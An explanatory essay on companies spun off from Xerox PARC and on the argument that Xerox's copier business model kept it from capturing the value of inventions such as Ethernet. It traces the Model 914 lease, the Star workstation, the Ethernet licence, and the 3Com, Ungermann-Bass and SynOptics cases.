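# Companies spun off from Xerox PARC and the business-model explanation of lost value

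## Xerox's copier business and the business-model explanation

The Xerox Corporation opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a laboratory in California, in 1970. Xerox made its money from office copiers and wanted a way into computing. During the 1970s, PARC's researchers built personal computers with graphical screens, the Ethernet network that linked them, and the laser printer. Xerox turned the laser printer into a large business. Several of the other inventions became valuable only after researchers left to start companies such as 3Com and Adobe. Thirty-five companies came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998.

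Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, argued that Xerox judged PARC's inventions by the business model of its copiers, whereas popular accounts often say that Xerox ignored them. A business model in this sense is how a firm turns a technology into revenue, including who uses it, what it does for them, who pays, what it costs and which other firms take part. Xerox's managers saw promise in inventions that suited the copier model, but thought those that needed a different model were poor investments, even if they had a great deal of latent value (value that a technology could yield under some business model but has not yet yielded). On this account, the ventures that succeeded outside Xerox did so by moving to a model unlike Xerox's.

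A related question now is whether the research group that invents an AI safety method is also the right organisation to maintain it, pay for it and get others to use it.

### The Model 914 copier

Xerox owed its existence to a technology that larger companies had turned down. In the late 1930s, Chester Carlson, a patent attorney with a physics degree, invented a way to copy documents using light and electricity. Companies expressed interest, but none would pay to develop it. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, agreed to back him in 1944, and two years later the Haloid Corporation approached Battelle about the work. Haloid was a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York, and its president, Joseph Wilson, needed a new source of growth. Over the 1950s he put $12.5 million into developing the process, more than Haloid's total profit for the decade, according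 to a chapter by Chesbrough and Rosenbloom in Branscomb, Morse and colleagues' *Managing Technical Risk* (2000).

The result was the Model 914, a desk-sized copier that took sheets of up to 9 by 14 inches and made good copies on plain paper. Offices at the time used either wet photographic methods or a low-quality dry heat process, and both needed special paper. These machines typically sold for $300. Their makers added a modest markup to the machine and a much larger one to the paper and supplies, as razor companies do with razors and blades. The average machine produced 15 to 20 copies a day, and 90% produced fewer than 100.

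The 914 made little sense under those terms. It cost an estimated $2,000 to manufacture, nearly seven times the going price of a copier. Its running costs per copy were about the same as those of the older machines, so buyers would have had no savings to offset the higher price. It also used plain paper, so its maker could not count on selling special paper afterwards.

Haloid looked for a larger partner, but Kodak, General Electric and IBM turned it down. IBM had commissioned a market study from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, dated 1 December 1958. The consultants could not identify an application for which the 914 was especially well suited, and thought this lack of a specific purpose might be its greatest weakness. They concluded that it had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". Chesbrough and Rosenbloom treat the study as competent work that rested on an unstated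 assumption that customers would buy the machine outright. The consultants reasonably doubted that an office making a few hundred copies a month would spend thousands of dollars on one. Other firms reached much the same view. In *My Years with Xerox*, his memoir of running Haloid's research, Dessauer (1971) recalled that market surveys by possible manufacturing partners predicted only a few thousand sales.

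Haloid, on its own, brought out the 914 in September 1959 and offered it for lease. A customer paid $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and about 4 cents for each copy after that. Haloid serviced and repaired the machine, and the customer could cancel on 15 days' notice.

Haloid was relying heavily on offices to change their habits and make more copies. An office that made 2,000 copies a month paid only $95, and at that rate Haloid needed about 21 months ($2,000 ÷ $95) to recover the cost of making the machine. Nine in ten of the office copiers then in use made fewer than 100 copies a day, or 2,000 over a month of 20 working days. If customers had gone on copying as before, almost none of them would have paid for an extra copy.

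Copying habits changed with the 914, whose users averaged 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days that is 40,000 copies, of which 38,000 carried the 4-cent charge. Those charges came to $1,520, and with the basic rent the machine brought in about $1,615 a month.

| Copies a day | Copies a month (20 working days) | Customer's monthly payment | Months to take in $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | $95 | 21 |
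| 100 | 2,000 | $95 | 21 |
| 200 | 4,000 | $175 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | $1,615 | 1.2 |

These figures leave out service calls, which Wilson expected to cost $25 each on average. One call a month would have cut the income from a lightly used machine to $70 and lengthened the 21 months to nearly 29, and the customer could return the machine at any time. The same call would have made little difference to a machine earning $1,615.

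Haloid therefore took on most of the risk, which made the offer attractive. An office could try an expensive machine for $95 and find out how much copying it wanted to do. Wilson accepted the consultants' description of the existing market, but he thought that cheap access to a better machine would change it.

The idea seems to have had a humbler origin than this summary suggests. According to Dessauer, Haloid's executives were trying to set fair prices, not design a new business model. They were stuck because a law office making fifty copies a day would never agree to pay the same rent as an insurance company that kept its machine busy through two shifts. Then someone, possibly Wilson, walked past the mail room and saw a secretary using a postage meter, which charges for the postage used. This led to the idea of putting a meter on each copier and charging for each copy.

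The lease also changed the engineering. Haloid owned the machines and paid for every repair, so Wilson showed his suppliers that if each of 5,000 machines needed one $25 service call a month, repairs would cost $1.5 million a year. He insisted on interchangeable parts made to much tighter tolerances than the suppliers were used to, and many of them protested. A firm selling copiers outright would have had less reason to insist on such parts over its suppliers' objections.

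Haloid, which renamed itself Xerox in 1961, could not keep up with the orders. Its revenue rose from $37.1 million in 1960 to $59.5 million in 1961. Thomas Watson of IBM telephoned Wilson to propose a joint programme after watching a televised demonstration of the 914, but Wilson declined. Revenue grew by an average of about 41% a year, reaching $2.5 billion by 1972.

Dessauer called the lease terms one of the best sales tools the company could have given its representatives, but he also credited the advertising and, above all, the sales force that Peter McColough had built. His memoir is an insider's account and generous to colleagues. The 914 is still unusually good evidence for the business-model explanation, because the consultants and Wilson assessed the same machine at the same manufacturing cost and differed mainly over how to charge for it. But nobody tried to sell the 914 outright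 in 1959, so the comparison is between a forecast for one model and the results of another.

### What a business model has to do

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom complained that people often used the term "business model" but seldom defined it. Their definition lists six functions, which the table shows alongside Xerox's copier business in the late 1970s.

| Function of a business model | Xerox's copier business |
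|---|---|
| State the value proposition: what the product does for its users | High-quality copies in high volume at a low monthly lease rate |
| Identify a market segment and say how the firm will get paid | Large companies and government bodies, paying for equipment, service and supplies |
| Define the value chain inside the firm, and the complementary assets that support it | Xerox designed and made whole copiers, sold them through its own sales force and repaired them with its own technicians |
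| Estimate costs and potential profit | A modest profit on equipment, a high one on supplies or on each copy |
| Place the firm in a value network | First with dry copying on plain paper; Xerox neither needed partners nor looked for them |
| Formulate a competitive strategy | Better technology, quality and capability than rivals |

Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, a sales force or service staff. The value network consists of the suppliers, resellers, customers and makers of related products who affect the value of what the firm sells. Xerox kept nearly all its complementary assets in house. It did its own research and manufacturing, lent customers the money for their machines, and made its own paper so that the sheets would feed properly.

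A firm starts with the value proposition, because it has to know who might want the technology, and for what, before it can decide anything else. Different customers may want different things from the same invention. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom therefore argue that a technology has no single inherent value and may earn a fortune if developed in one direction but nothing in another. Once the firm has chosen a market, it can estimate what buyers will pay, which limits what the product may cost to make. Price and cost together give a target profit margin, which the firm needs to justify the capital. Engineers also use the choice of market to decide which trade-offs to make, for example between cost and performance, and what they can leave out. Chesbrough later reduced the six functions to two, creating value and capturing a portion of it.

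Much of this resembles business strategy, and the sixth function is called a strategy. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom distinguish the two in three ways. First, a business model begins with value for the customer and gives only some attention to how the firm keeps a share of it, whereas strategy concentrates on defending profits against present and future rivals. Second, a business model usually leaves out financing, on the assumption that a parent company or venture capitalists will provide the money, so it covers little about the return to shareholders. Third, writers on strategy generally assume that managers have plenty of reliable information and choose by careful analysis, while Chesbrough and Rosenbloom assume that managers know rather little about an early technology and its market, and that past success biases what they do know.

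The first two distinctions are matters of emphasis. The argument about Xerox depends on the third, under which a business model describes how a firm earns money and also affects what its managers are able to see.

### How success hardened into a dominant logic

For that claim Chesbrough and Rosenbloom drew on the idea of a dominant logic, which C. K. Prahalad and Richard Bettis had published in 1986. A dominant logic is the set of beliefs and rules of thumb that managers take from past success and use to judge new proposals. Managers in different parts of a large company can coordinate more easily if they share a sense of what a good opportunity looks like, and they waste less time on poor ones. But they also reject good proposals that are unfamiliar, often without noticing that they have made a choice.

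Xerox's business logic came from the meter on its 914 copier. Revenue rose with every copy, so the company worked on making its machines faster and keeping them running. David Kearns, a later chief executive, described a slow copier as "money plucked out of our pocket". This reasoning was sound for Xerox's existing customers, but it left the company weak in small machines. In the 1970s Xerox settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, and had to license its patents and offer its machines for sale as well as on lease. Kodak and IBM then entered the market for large copiers, and Japanese manufacturers entered at the low end with different machines, prices and sales channels. The focus on fast machines had thus hurt Xerox's copier business before computers became an issue.

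The theory allows that large companies can handle new technology, and the earlier chapter in Branscomb and colleagues gives two cases that support this reading. Many of the leading drug companies stayed in front through the enormous scientific change from organic and synthetic chemistry to genetics. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom attribute this to how little the business around the science changed. Firms still relied on patents, needed approval from the regulator, and sold to the doctors who wrote the prescriptions. DuPont, the American chemical company, shows a bias in the opposite direction. It sold synthetic fibres to manufacturers very profitably, with a large technical staff to help them use the material, and nylon made that approach look unbeatable. In the 1960s DuPont went on applying it to new materials with too little scrutiny. Some of them, such as the stretch fibre Lycra, did very well,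 but Corfam, a substitute for leather, failed publicly.

A familiar model can therefore lead a firm to spend too much as well as too little. If the theory is right, PARC inventions that suited Xerox's copier model should have found ready support and done well, and those that did not should have struggled for as long as Xerox handled them in its usual way.

### PARC and two products sold the Xerox way

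McColough, who had led sales of the 914, became chief executive in 1968, as copier revenue growth was beginning to flatten. He announced a new direction, "The Architecture of Information". In 1969 Xerox bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars, and the next year it founded PARC. The computer maker did badly, and Xerox closed it in 1975. PARC had generous budgets and few restrictions on what its researchers could explore, and it did far better than anyone had expected.

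PARC's first commercial success was the high-speed laser printer, which Xerox brought to market in 1977. For Xerox, a fast printer for large organisations was much like a big copier. It printed pages in high volume, used up supplies and needed regular service, and Xerox already had people calling on that kind of customer. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that the copier business model worked very well for the printer and produced a large and profitable new business. Managers did not have to rethink how to earn money from it.

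Xerox set up a division in Dallas to sell office products, but resistance from corporate executives delayed any product based on PARC's more advanced work. In April 1981 the company introduced the Star, a workstation with a mouse, windows and small pictures of documents and folders on the screen. *The Xerox Star* (1989), a retrospective by several of the workstation's designers, explains that a separate development department built it, drawing on PARC's research and some of its staff. Press accounts often credit PARC itself.

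Xerox sold the Star as the centre of a turnkey system, a complete package of hardware, software and service from one vendor. Customers could not add equipment or programs from other firms. A direct sales force offered it mainly to the thousand largest American companies, and a field service organisation supported it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom put the price of one workstation at $16,995, while Xerox (1981) announced it at $16,595 with basic software. A single workstation was of limited use because the Star relied on a network and a shared printer. With those included, a system for three users cost over $100,000. At $16,995 each, the three workstations made up about half of that.

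Xerox rented out the Star for $695 a month, but only on a one-year lease, so a customer had to commit $8,340 before adding a network or printer. In 1959 a customer could try a 914 copier for $95 and return it on 15 days' notice. Xerox kept the copier business's sales force, service staff and habit of supplying everything itself, but dropped the low-cost trial that had let customers discover a use for an unfamiliar machine. The Star also had no equivalent of the copy meter, so a customer who came to depend on it paid no more than one who barely used it.

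In February 1984, The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* described the Star as slow-selling and reported a price cut from $15,055 to $9,995. Estimates of the number sold vary widely. *Xerox Star and Macintosh*, a critique from about that time, says it would be surprising if Xerox had sold more than 10,000, while Westport Tech Museum's *Today in Computer History (April 27th, 1981)* puts the figure at about 25,000.

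The Star's designers' own account of what went wrong gives the business-model explanation considerable support. They had paid too little attention to the cheap stand-alone personal computers that other firms were selling. They had priced the Star close to shared minicomputers, although it competed with much cheaper desktop machines. Xerox had kept its networking and printing technologies proprietary for fear of losing its advantage, and other companies' alternatives became the industry standards. The Star was closed to outside programs, so customers could use only the applications Xerox had thought of, which at first did not include a spreadsheet.

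Other items on the list have little to do with business models. The Star was slow, and its designers regretted not setting firm performance goals and cutting the features that kept it from meeting them. They also thought that dividing the work between Palo Alto and El Segundo had probably been a mistake. Xerox officials conceded to the Journal that they had done a "lousy job" of marketing computers. A faster and better-marketed Star might have sold more under the same business model, though it would still have competed with personal computers that sold for a fraction of its price.

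Xerox changed the product before it changed its sales method. By 1985 it had a successor that could run popular personal computer programs and started at $4,995. When it announced the machine, Xerox (1985) still planned to market its new office systems through its general sales force of 4,000 people, which had 25 years of experience in the office market.

### Which companies count as spin-offs

Some of PARC's scientists left to build businesses around single components, because they thought Xerox was moving too slowly or objected to its insistence on proprietary standards and complete systems. One of them, Robert Metcalfe, obtained a licence to the Ethernet patents for $1,000. Through the 1980s and 1990s, Xerox sold several PARC technologies inside its integrated systems, while new companies sold related technologies separately. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom saw this as an unusual chance to compare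 business models where the technologies and markets were similar.

They took their cases from a survey by Chesbrough of all the spin-offs he could find. To enter it, a company had to meet three conditions:

- Researchers at a Xerox research centre had begun the technology or worked on it for at least a year. This left out technology that Xerox had merely licensed from elsewhere, but let in technology that came with an acquisition and that Xerox then developed further.
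- At least one Xerox researcher had left with the technology and joined the new company as an employee. A plain sale or licence of a patent did not qualify.
- The technology and the researcher had gone into a new legal company, separate from Xerox. This made it possible to follow what happened to the technology afterwards, which is hard to do when it disappears into a large existing firm.

The last condition excludes much of what left PARC. Charles Simonyi, who had helped write the Bravo document editor there, went to Microsoft and led the development of Word. The Star's designers describe Word as a direct descendant of BravoX, Bravo's successor. Another member of the BravoX team went to Apple and wrote the word processor for its Lisa computer. Neither case counts, because Microsoft and Apple already existed. The survey therefore measures only one of the ways value left Xerox, and the total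 was certainly larger.

Chesbrough counted companies whether or not Xerox had approved of their departure. His thirty-five include some whose founders left after long arguments with management and others that Xerox planned and funded.

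## 3Com and SynOptics: two companies built on Ethernet

Two of the thirty-five companies, 3Com and SynOptics, sold products for Ethernet, the network that PARC's researchers built to link their personal computers. Robert Metcalfe started 3Com in 1979, and Andrew Ludwick and Ronald Schmidt started SynOptics in 1985. Xerox also sold Ethernet in the Star and its other office systems.

### How Ethernet works

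Ethernet is a technology for local area networks, which connect computers, printers and other machines within a building or a group of nearby buildings. In the early versions, a single coaxial cable, like the kind used for television aerials, ran past all the machines. To send a file, a computer divided it into packets, labelled each with the address of the receiving machine, and put them on the cable. The packets reached every machine, but each machine kept only those addressed to it.

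Only one machine could use the cable at a time, so a sender first waited for the cable to fall quiet. If two machines started together, their packets collided, and each waited a random interval before trying again. Xerox's *Evolution of the Ethernet* (1981) stresses that the cable had no central control and that the machines shared access among themselves. IBM's rival design, Token Ring, passed an electronic token from machine to machine, and only the machine with the token could send. This prevented collisions but required extra mechanisms to detect a lost token and decide which machine should issue a new one, as The Register's *Ethernet at 40* (2013) explains.

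Any manufacturer's equipment could join an Ethernet if it followed the same rules, and the network became more useful as more manufacturers adopted them. Suppose an office has ten machines from Xerox and ten from Digital Equipment Corporation (Digital), then the second-largest computer company. A network that works only with Xerox equipment connects 45 pairs of machines (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while one that works with all twenty connects 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Counting pairs exaggerates the benefit, because many of those pairs have no reason to exchange data, but an office gets much more use from a printer that all its computers can reach.

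Wider support also made the equipment cheaper. In *Sponsors, Communities, and Standards*, von Burg and Kenney (2003) compared Ethernet with Token Ring and found that Token Ring was technically superior at first. But IBM made it hard for other firms to succeed as component suppliers. Ethernet's sponsors encouraged other suppliers, who lowered costs and improved the technology so much that Token Ring lost. A company that wanted to make money from Ethernet therefore had to think about its value network, which Xerox had been able to ignore in its copier business.

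### The $1,000 licence

Metcalfe invented Ethernet in 1973, and PARC was using it by 1975. From 1976 he managed some of the work that led to the Star. He left in January 1979, impatient with Xerox but unsure what company he would start. The following month he met Gordon Bell, the head of research and development at Digital, who asked him to design a network for the company. Metcalfe told Computer Weekly that he refused because he felt loyal to Xerox and had already designed the best network he knew, so a second one could only be worse. The two men decided instead to write to Xerox and propose that the companies make their products compatible over Ethernet.

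Bell later gave a slightly different account in emails with Metcalfe (Metcalfe and Bell, 2017). He recalled asking a visiting team from Xerox how to get Ethernet accepted as a standard. They advised him to write to their management, then dictated the letter while he typed. If he remembered correctly, some of the pressure on Xerox to share Ethernet came from its own staff.

Xerox held four patents on Ethernet and gave Metcalfe a non-exclusive licence to them for a single payment of $1,000, about a seventeenth of the price of one Star workstation. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom call this a strategic choice rather than a blunder, even though 3Com's market value later exceeded Xerox's. Xerox used many Digital computers and wanted to connect its own printers and workstations to them, which it could hardly do without Digital's help.

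Xerox charged Digital and the chip maker Intel $1,000 each, the same price as Metcalfe, according to History of Computer Communications' *DIX (Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel, and Xerox)*, part of an online history that draws on interviews with the participants. Xerox wanted most of its payment in kind. Intel had to manufacture the chips, and Digital had to design and make a low-cost transceiver, the part that connects a machine to the cable. All three companies had to adopt Ethernet as a standard for their future products, though they could use other networks too. David Liddle, who led the work for Xerox, recalled taking the plan to Peter McColough, who quickly approved of trading the patent rights for improvements and commitments.

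Competitors were telling customers that Xerox's network was expensive and always would be, so Liddle wanted a chip manufacturer to promise cheap components and a partner with Digital's reputation for inexpensive equipment. Network Computing's *Metcalfe* reports a later panel discussion in which Liddle said that licensees paid a one-time fee and could not alter the technology, since their products had to work with everyone else's. Metcalfe concluded that "'Ethernet' is a business model".

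Chesbrough and Rosenbloom still think the dominant logic of the copier business influenced the decision. The terms suited what Xerox already sold but placed little or no value on other businesses that might grow out of Ethernet, and they infer that managers may have filtered out those possibilities. They add that open standards were highly unusual in the computer industry in 1979, so Xerox could have foreseen Ethernet's eventual value only if it had fully understood what competing through an open standard would mean.

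This is possible, but the low fee is weak evidence for it, because a higher fee might have earned Xerox less. Phil Kaufman, who led the project at Intel, said in the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Phil Kaufman* (2010) that he and others would have turned elsewhere if Xerox had held on to its patents. Xerox probably gave up more by not owning part of 3Com than by charging too little for the licence. It could have asked Metcalfe for shares, but in 1979 3Com was one man's consulting business, and wanting a stake in it would have taken unusual foresight.

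### Digital, Intel and Xerox publish a standard

Intel joined the talks partly by accident. Metcalfe was visiting the National Bureau of Standards when he heard that someone from Intel had just been there, looking for uses for a fast new chip technology. He called Intel, arranged a visit, and explained Ethernet to thirty or forty people for free. Lawyers then advised against a three-way agreement. Metcalfe says in *Robert Metcalfe and the Founding of 3Com* (History of Computer Communications) that he got around this with help from Howard Charney, a former college roommate who practised antitrust law. The companies could meet if their purpose was to expand markets and write standards for public release. Liddle remembered the problem as intellectual property. Xerox eventually signed separate agreements with Digital and Intel.

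Bell was impatient with his own engineers at Digital. In a memo of 29 October 1979, among the papers of Metcalfe and Bell, he urged them to adopt Ethernet "AS IS" because their current plan meant waiting at least two years for chips. He also turned away other companies that asked to join the design team, since eight good people were already on it and he thought more would get in the way.

Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel and Xerox published their specification, *The Ethernet*, on 30 September 1980, and Intel paid to print about 25,000 copies. It was an open standard that other firms could build to, but according to a notice in the document, publication gave them no licence to Xerox's patents, so they still had to obtain one from Xerox.

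When the Ethernet specification was published, a committee of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, was writing its own standard for local networks. Many of its members resented being handed a finished design. In December 1980, supporters of token passing, including IBM, failed to win the three-quarters majority they needed. Ethernet's supporters could not have reached it either, so the committee decided to write two standards, according to *IEEE Committee 802 and DIX* in History of Computer Communications.

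Other computer makers adopted Ethernet anyway. By November 1981 the British company ICL was committed to it, because customers such as Citibank and Barclays wanted a way to connect their many small computers. ICL's president told Bell that his engineers thought little of the more advanced parts of Xerox's networking software but liked Ethernet's commercial momentum. Nineteen companies agreed on a single Ethernet specification in December 1982, without waiting for the IEEE to approve it. By then 3Com had arrived indirectly at the product that would make it successful.

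### 3Com waits for a personal computer

Metcalfe and Gregory Shaw incorporated 3Com on 4 June 1979. The name stood for computers, communication and compatibility. Metcalfe wanted to connect desktop computers, but few were worth connecting yet. The Apple II was just finding customers beyond hobbyists, and IBM did not sell a personal computer until two years later.

3Com supported itself through contracts. General Electric paid it three or four hundred thousand dollars to work on a home network, which allowed Metcalfe to expand the company from one person to ten. Exxon, which had an office-equipment business, then paid for 3Com's first three products. These connected Digital's minicomputers, which served several users at once, to an Ethernet. Metcalfe had a licence to the patents, but he could not use XNS, the software rules by which Xerox's machines exchanged data over the network. He had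 managed its development, but Xerox still kept it secret. 3Com instead adopted TCP, a public alternative that later became one of the foundations of the internet.

Venture capitalists were hard to convince. 3Com had taken in only $281,000 in the year to May 1980, and the investors worried that Exxon, which had rights to the products, could put it out of business. They also wanted an experienced manager. Metcalfe challenged them to find one, and they introduced him to Bill Krause of Hewlett-Packard, who joined as president. On 27 February 1981, three funds invested $1.1 million at a valuation of $7.6 million, which gave outside investors about 14% of the company. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say that the business plan was necessarily vague because the markets did not exist yet, and that the investors were backing Metcalfe's vision and his engineers.

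That spring Krause pointed out that nobody would pay $4,000 to connect a $2,000 computer. Metcalfe remembered a wider gap, between a $1,500 Apple II and a $4,300 Ethernet connection. Krause wanted to bring the cost down over five years by putting more of the circuitry on each chip. Colleagues suggested products for the computers already on sale, or a box for connecting terminals (screens and keyboards that relied on a central computer), which were making money for a competitor, Ungermann-Bass. Metcalfe refused both. He called terminals "a relatively low grade application of my technology", according to History of Computer Communications' *3Com*, and regarded existing personal computers as little more than toys.

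IBM introduced its PC in August 1981. Metcalfe bought one and left it in the design laboratory, where his engineers worked out how much space and power an Ethernet card could use. A card would then have cost nearly as much as the computer. 3Com began developing a cheaper chip with a new company, Seeq, and raised just over $2 million more in January 1982.

In April 1982 3Com's managers planned a new range, EtherSeries, which included a card that fitted inside an IBM PC and a file server that up to 20 PCs could share. According to History of Computer Communications, 3Com could not afford to develop this range and improve its minicomputer products at the same time, so it put all its development money into EtherSeries. It kept selling the older products for as long as they made a profit.

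Metcalfe had expected to make complete products and sell them through his own sales force, as most computer companies did. A directory that he and his wife compiled after he left Xerox helped change his mind. It listed independent sellers of local networks across the United States. They sold hundreds of copies at $125 each and published a new edition every year for five years. From the directory, Metcalfe saw how many firms could sell 3Com's products. 3Com sold EtherSeries through independent resellers and computer shops, and in 1983 a new chain, Businessland, became an important outlet.

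3Com had sales of $4.7 million and a profit of $15,000 in the year to May 1983. In the next six months it sold $6.2 million, 44% of which came from the PC range. The company went public in March 1984 at a value of $80 million.

By then, five of the six functions of 3Com's business model had changed. The table compares the company's early plans and products with what it was doing by 1983.

| Function | 3Com in 1979–81 | 3Com by 1983 | What triggered the change |
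|---|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Connect minicomputers to a network | Let IBM PCs share files and printers | The arrival of the IBM PC |
| Market segment | Mainly technical users of Digital's machines | Companies buying IBM PCs | The IBM PC, and too little money to serve both markets |
| Value chain | Complete products and, in time, its own sales force | Cards and servers sold by other firms | The directory of sellers and the growth of computer shops |
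| Costs and profit | About $4,300 a connection, in small numbers | Low unit cost and high volume | The low price of PCs, and new chips |
| Value network | Digital, Intel and Xerox | IBM's customers, Seeq and resellers as well | The choice of the PC market |
| Competitive strategy | Build to the open Ethernet standard | The same, through new sales channels | Little change |

Metcalfe had the open standard and the desktop market in mind before he had a product. 3Com learned only part of its business model by trial and error, mostly how to reach those customers and at what cost.

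### Ungermann-Bass and its lead in the earlier market

Ralph Ungermann and Charlie Bass founded their company in July 1979, a month after 3Com. They came from Zilog, a chip maker owned by Exxon. Ungermann had spoken to about fifty companies and noticed that every computer manufacturer hoped to control its customers by controlling the network. He thought customers wanted a network that would connect whatever machines they already owned.

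In July 1980 Ungermann-Bass became the first company to ship Ethernet equipment separately from a complete system. Its product connected 8 to 32 terminals to the network. Even Xerox became a customer. One of Ungermann-Bass's engineers recalled in History of Computer Communications' *Ungermann-Bass* that Xerox had neglected to give the Star a way to communicate with other manufacturers' equipment and needed a solution quickly.

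By 1982 Ungermann-Bass led the minicomputer market, with much larger sales than 3Com. It sold mainly to scientists and engineers, either directly or through specialist resellers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that this success may have locked it into a business model poorly suited to the PC.

The timing of its products gives some support to this. According to *Ungermann Bass Net One* (1984), the company had delivered more than 700 networks but first shipped a card for the IBM PC in January 1984. 3Com had planned to launch its card 15 months earlier, in October 1982. But having too many projects could have delayed Ungermann-Bass's PC card as easily as loyalty to an old market. In 1981 it opened a second engineering office to develop networks for broadband cable, a different technology, and a manager who joined that February found the company "going in a million directions".

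Metcalfe's patience also looks wiser now than it could have at the time. He turned down a growing market, where Ungermann-Bass was selling customers something they could use immediately, in favour of one that did not yet exist. If IBM had waited another two years, 3Com might have run out of money.

Ungermann-Bass was a young company backed by venture capital and had been selling networks for about two years. If it was locked into its business model, large size and a long history were not the cause. A new firm may be freer than Xerox to choose its first business model, but it can become attached to that model quickly.

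In January 1987, 3Com's board decided that the company should concentrate on communications equipment, and 3Com merged that year with Bridge Communications, which made such equipment. Krause nevertheless kept supporting Metcalfe's plan to sell computers and software for office workgroups. History of Computer Communications reports that he eventually judged this "a serious strategic error" and said he had underestimated how strongly customers preferred industry-standard products. The Star's designers had admitted a similar mistake.

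3Com left the market for network operating systems in 1990 under pressure from Microsoft and Novell, according to Computerwoche's *3Com*. Its network cards continued to do well, and IEEE Computer Society's *Robert M. Metcalfe* puts the number installed at more than two million. 3Com later bought the modem maker U.S. Robotics, and Hewlett-Packard acquired 3Com in 2010.

### SynOptics and the wires already in the building

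Ethernet's original cable ran past each machine in turn, and installing it in an existing office could mean opening the walls. Telephone wiring is instead laid out as a star, with a separate wire from each desk to a central cupboard. A network with that layout is easier to maintain because a technician can find and fix most faults in one place.

At PARC, Schmidt had made Ethernet work in a star layout over fibre-optic cable. Ludwick's job at Xerox was to identify technologies that could become products. They left in 1985 to form SynOptics. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that the founders intended to supply everything a customer needed to run Ethernet over fibre, including the cable, hardware, software and installation. This plan, familiar to them from Xerox, would have required a large installation and service organisation, a direct sales force for bigger customers, and resellers for small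 accounts.

SynOptics never built that organisation. Its founders discovered that Ethernet could run at high speed over copper wires that IBM's customers had already installed for Token Ring. Those customers could get a faster network without buying new cable, and SynOptics could leave installation, service and most of the selling to resellers. Schmidt had been experimenting with copper just before he left PARC, but according to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, the importance of the work became clear only after he and Ludwick had formed the company.

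Derdak, in *SynOptics Communications, Inc*, places the discovery earlier. IBM announced its new cabling in 1984, and Ludwick and Schmidt quickly saw that it could displace Ethernet. Schmidt began adapting Ethernet to similar copper wire in his laboratory at PARC, and Ludwick wrote a business plan around it. In this version, the founders had much of their new model before Xerox let them go. Holloway and Morgridge (1998), in *Synoptics*, also say the pair first developed their project inside PARC. They tried to interest Xerox's divisions and existing Ethernet suppliers in running the network over telephone wires, and started a company when both declined.

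Xerox was more generous to SynOptics than it had been to Metcalfe. It let the founders take the technology and received shares in the company. The founders also took much of their laboratory equipment and paid Xerox some money for it later. Chesbrough notes in *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* that having the equipment immediately was a real help. SynOptics began work in June 1985 with 12 employees in a trailer.

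SynOptics' first product, LattisNet, was a hub, a box in the wiring cupboard that connected the wires from all the desks. It initially used IBM-type shielded copper cable. Schmidt then turned to ordinary telephone wire, which was cheaper and already ran through most American offices. Many engineers expected radio interference to make telephone wire useless for Ethernet, and the people at Xerox who had approved the spin-off doubted both the technology and the market. SynOptics introduced a working telephone-wire product in 1987.

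SynOptics' revenue was $1.8 million in 1986, $6.1 million in 1987 and $40.1 million in 1988. Most of this early growth came after the move to telephone wire. IBM's cabling had let the company start without installers of its own, but telephone wire opened a much larger market.

| Function | Original fibre-optic plan | Model that followed | What triggered the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | A fast network on new fibre-optic cable | A fast network on wires already in the building | Schmidt's experiments with copper |
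| Market segment | Companies willing to install fibre | IBM's Token Ring customers, then offices with telephone wiring | IBM's cabling system, then the 1987 product |
| Value chain | A complete system, with installation and service staff | Hubs, boards and software; resellers did the rest | No need to lay new cable |
| Costs and profit | Expensive installation | High development costs, low installation costs | The same |
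| Value network | Resellers for small accounts only | Resellers generally, and IBM's installed wiring | The same |
| Competitive strategy | A pioneering fibre technology | Performance and speed to market | Little clear change |

Almost all of these changes came from one technical result, which made new cable unnecessary and gave SynOptics much less reason to employ installers. 3Com's changes had several causes and took about three years.

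SynOptics soon attracted competitors. By the end of 1991 its share of the hub market had fallen from nearly 100% to about 40%, and it cut most of its prices by roughly 40%. Its profits fell, but sales kept growing and reached $388 million in 1992. In October 1994 it merged with Wellfleet Communications, which made equipment for connecting networks. The combined company, Bay Networks, became part of the Canadian firm Nortel in 1998.

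### Could these businesses have grown up inside Xerox?

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom infer that a model like 3Com's would not have evolved if Ethernet had stayed inside Xerox. They say much the same of SynOptics, because Xerox's managers would have had little incentive to promote a product that was used mainly to speed up IBM networks and did little for sales of Xerox's own equipment.

One important part of 3Com's model did start inside Xerox. Liddle wanted other companies to build Ethernet products, and said of that period, "I didn't want any proprietary network." McColough agreed to license the patents cheaply. Metcalfe pushed hard for this from outside, but Xerox's management accepted it while copiers were still the company's main source of profit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dominant logic kept everyone in charge from seeing the value of openness.

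Xerox was much less open about the software that ran over the network. In the summer of 1983 it announced that it would release no more of the higher-level XNS protocols, which covered filing, printing and electronic mail. 3Com had built parts of XNS into EtherSeries and had hoped for the rest. Yogen Dalal, who had managed XNS at Xerox, explained in History of Computer Communications that Xerox was content for others to make connecting hardware but did not want them to build servers that would compete with the Star. 3Com was selling file and printer sharing to owners of IBM PCs. To run that business itself, Xerox would have had to help its customers use cheaper computers in place of its own.

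The inference about 3Com is therefore strongest for its choice of customers and products, and weak for its use of an open standard. Even the idea for those customers and products could occur to someone at a large company. Before Krause joined 3Com, he drew up a strategy for Hewlett-Packard to connect PCs over Ethernet as an alternative to its own minicomputer, arguing that it was better for the company to "eat its own young" than to let a competitor do so. He left before it became clear whether Hewlett-Packard would carry out the strategy.

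The evidence is more direct for SynOptics, because its founders offered their idea to Xerox's divisions and were turned down. But existing Ethernet suppliers, which had no copier business to protect, also turned it down. Doubts about whether telephone wire would work could explain both refusals.

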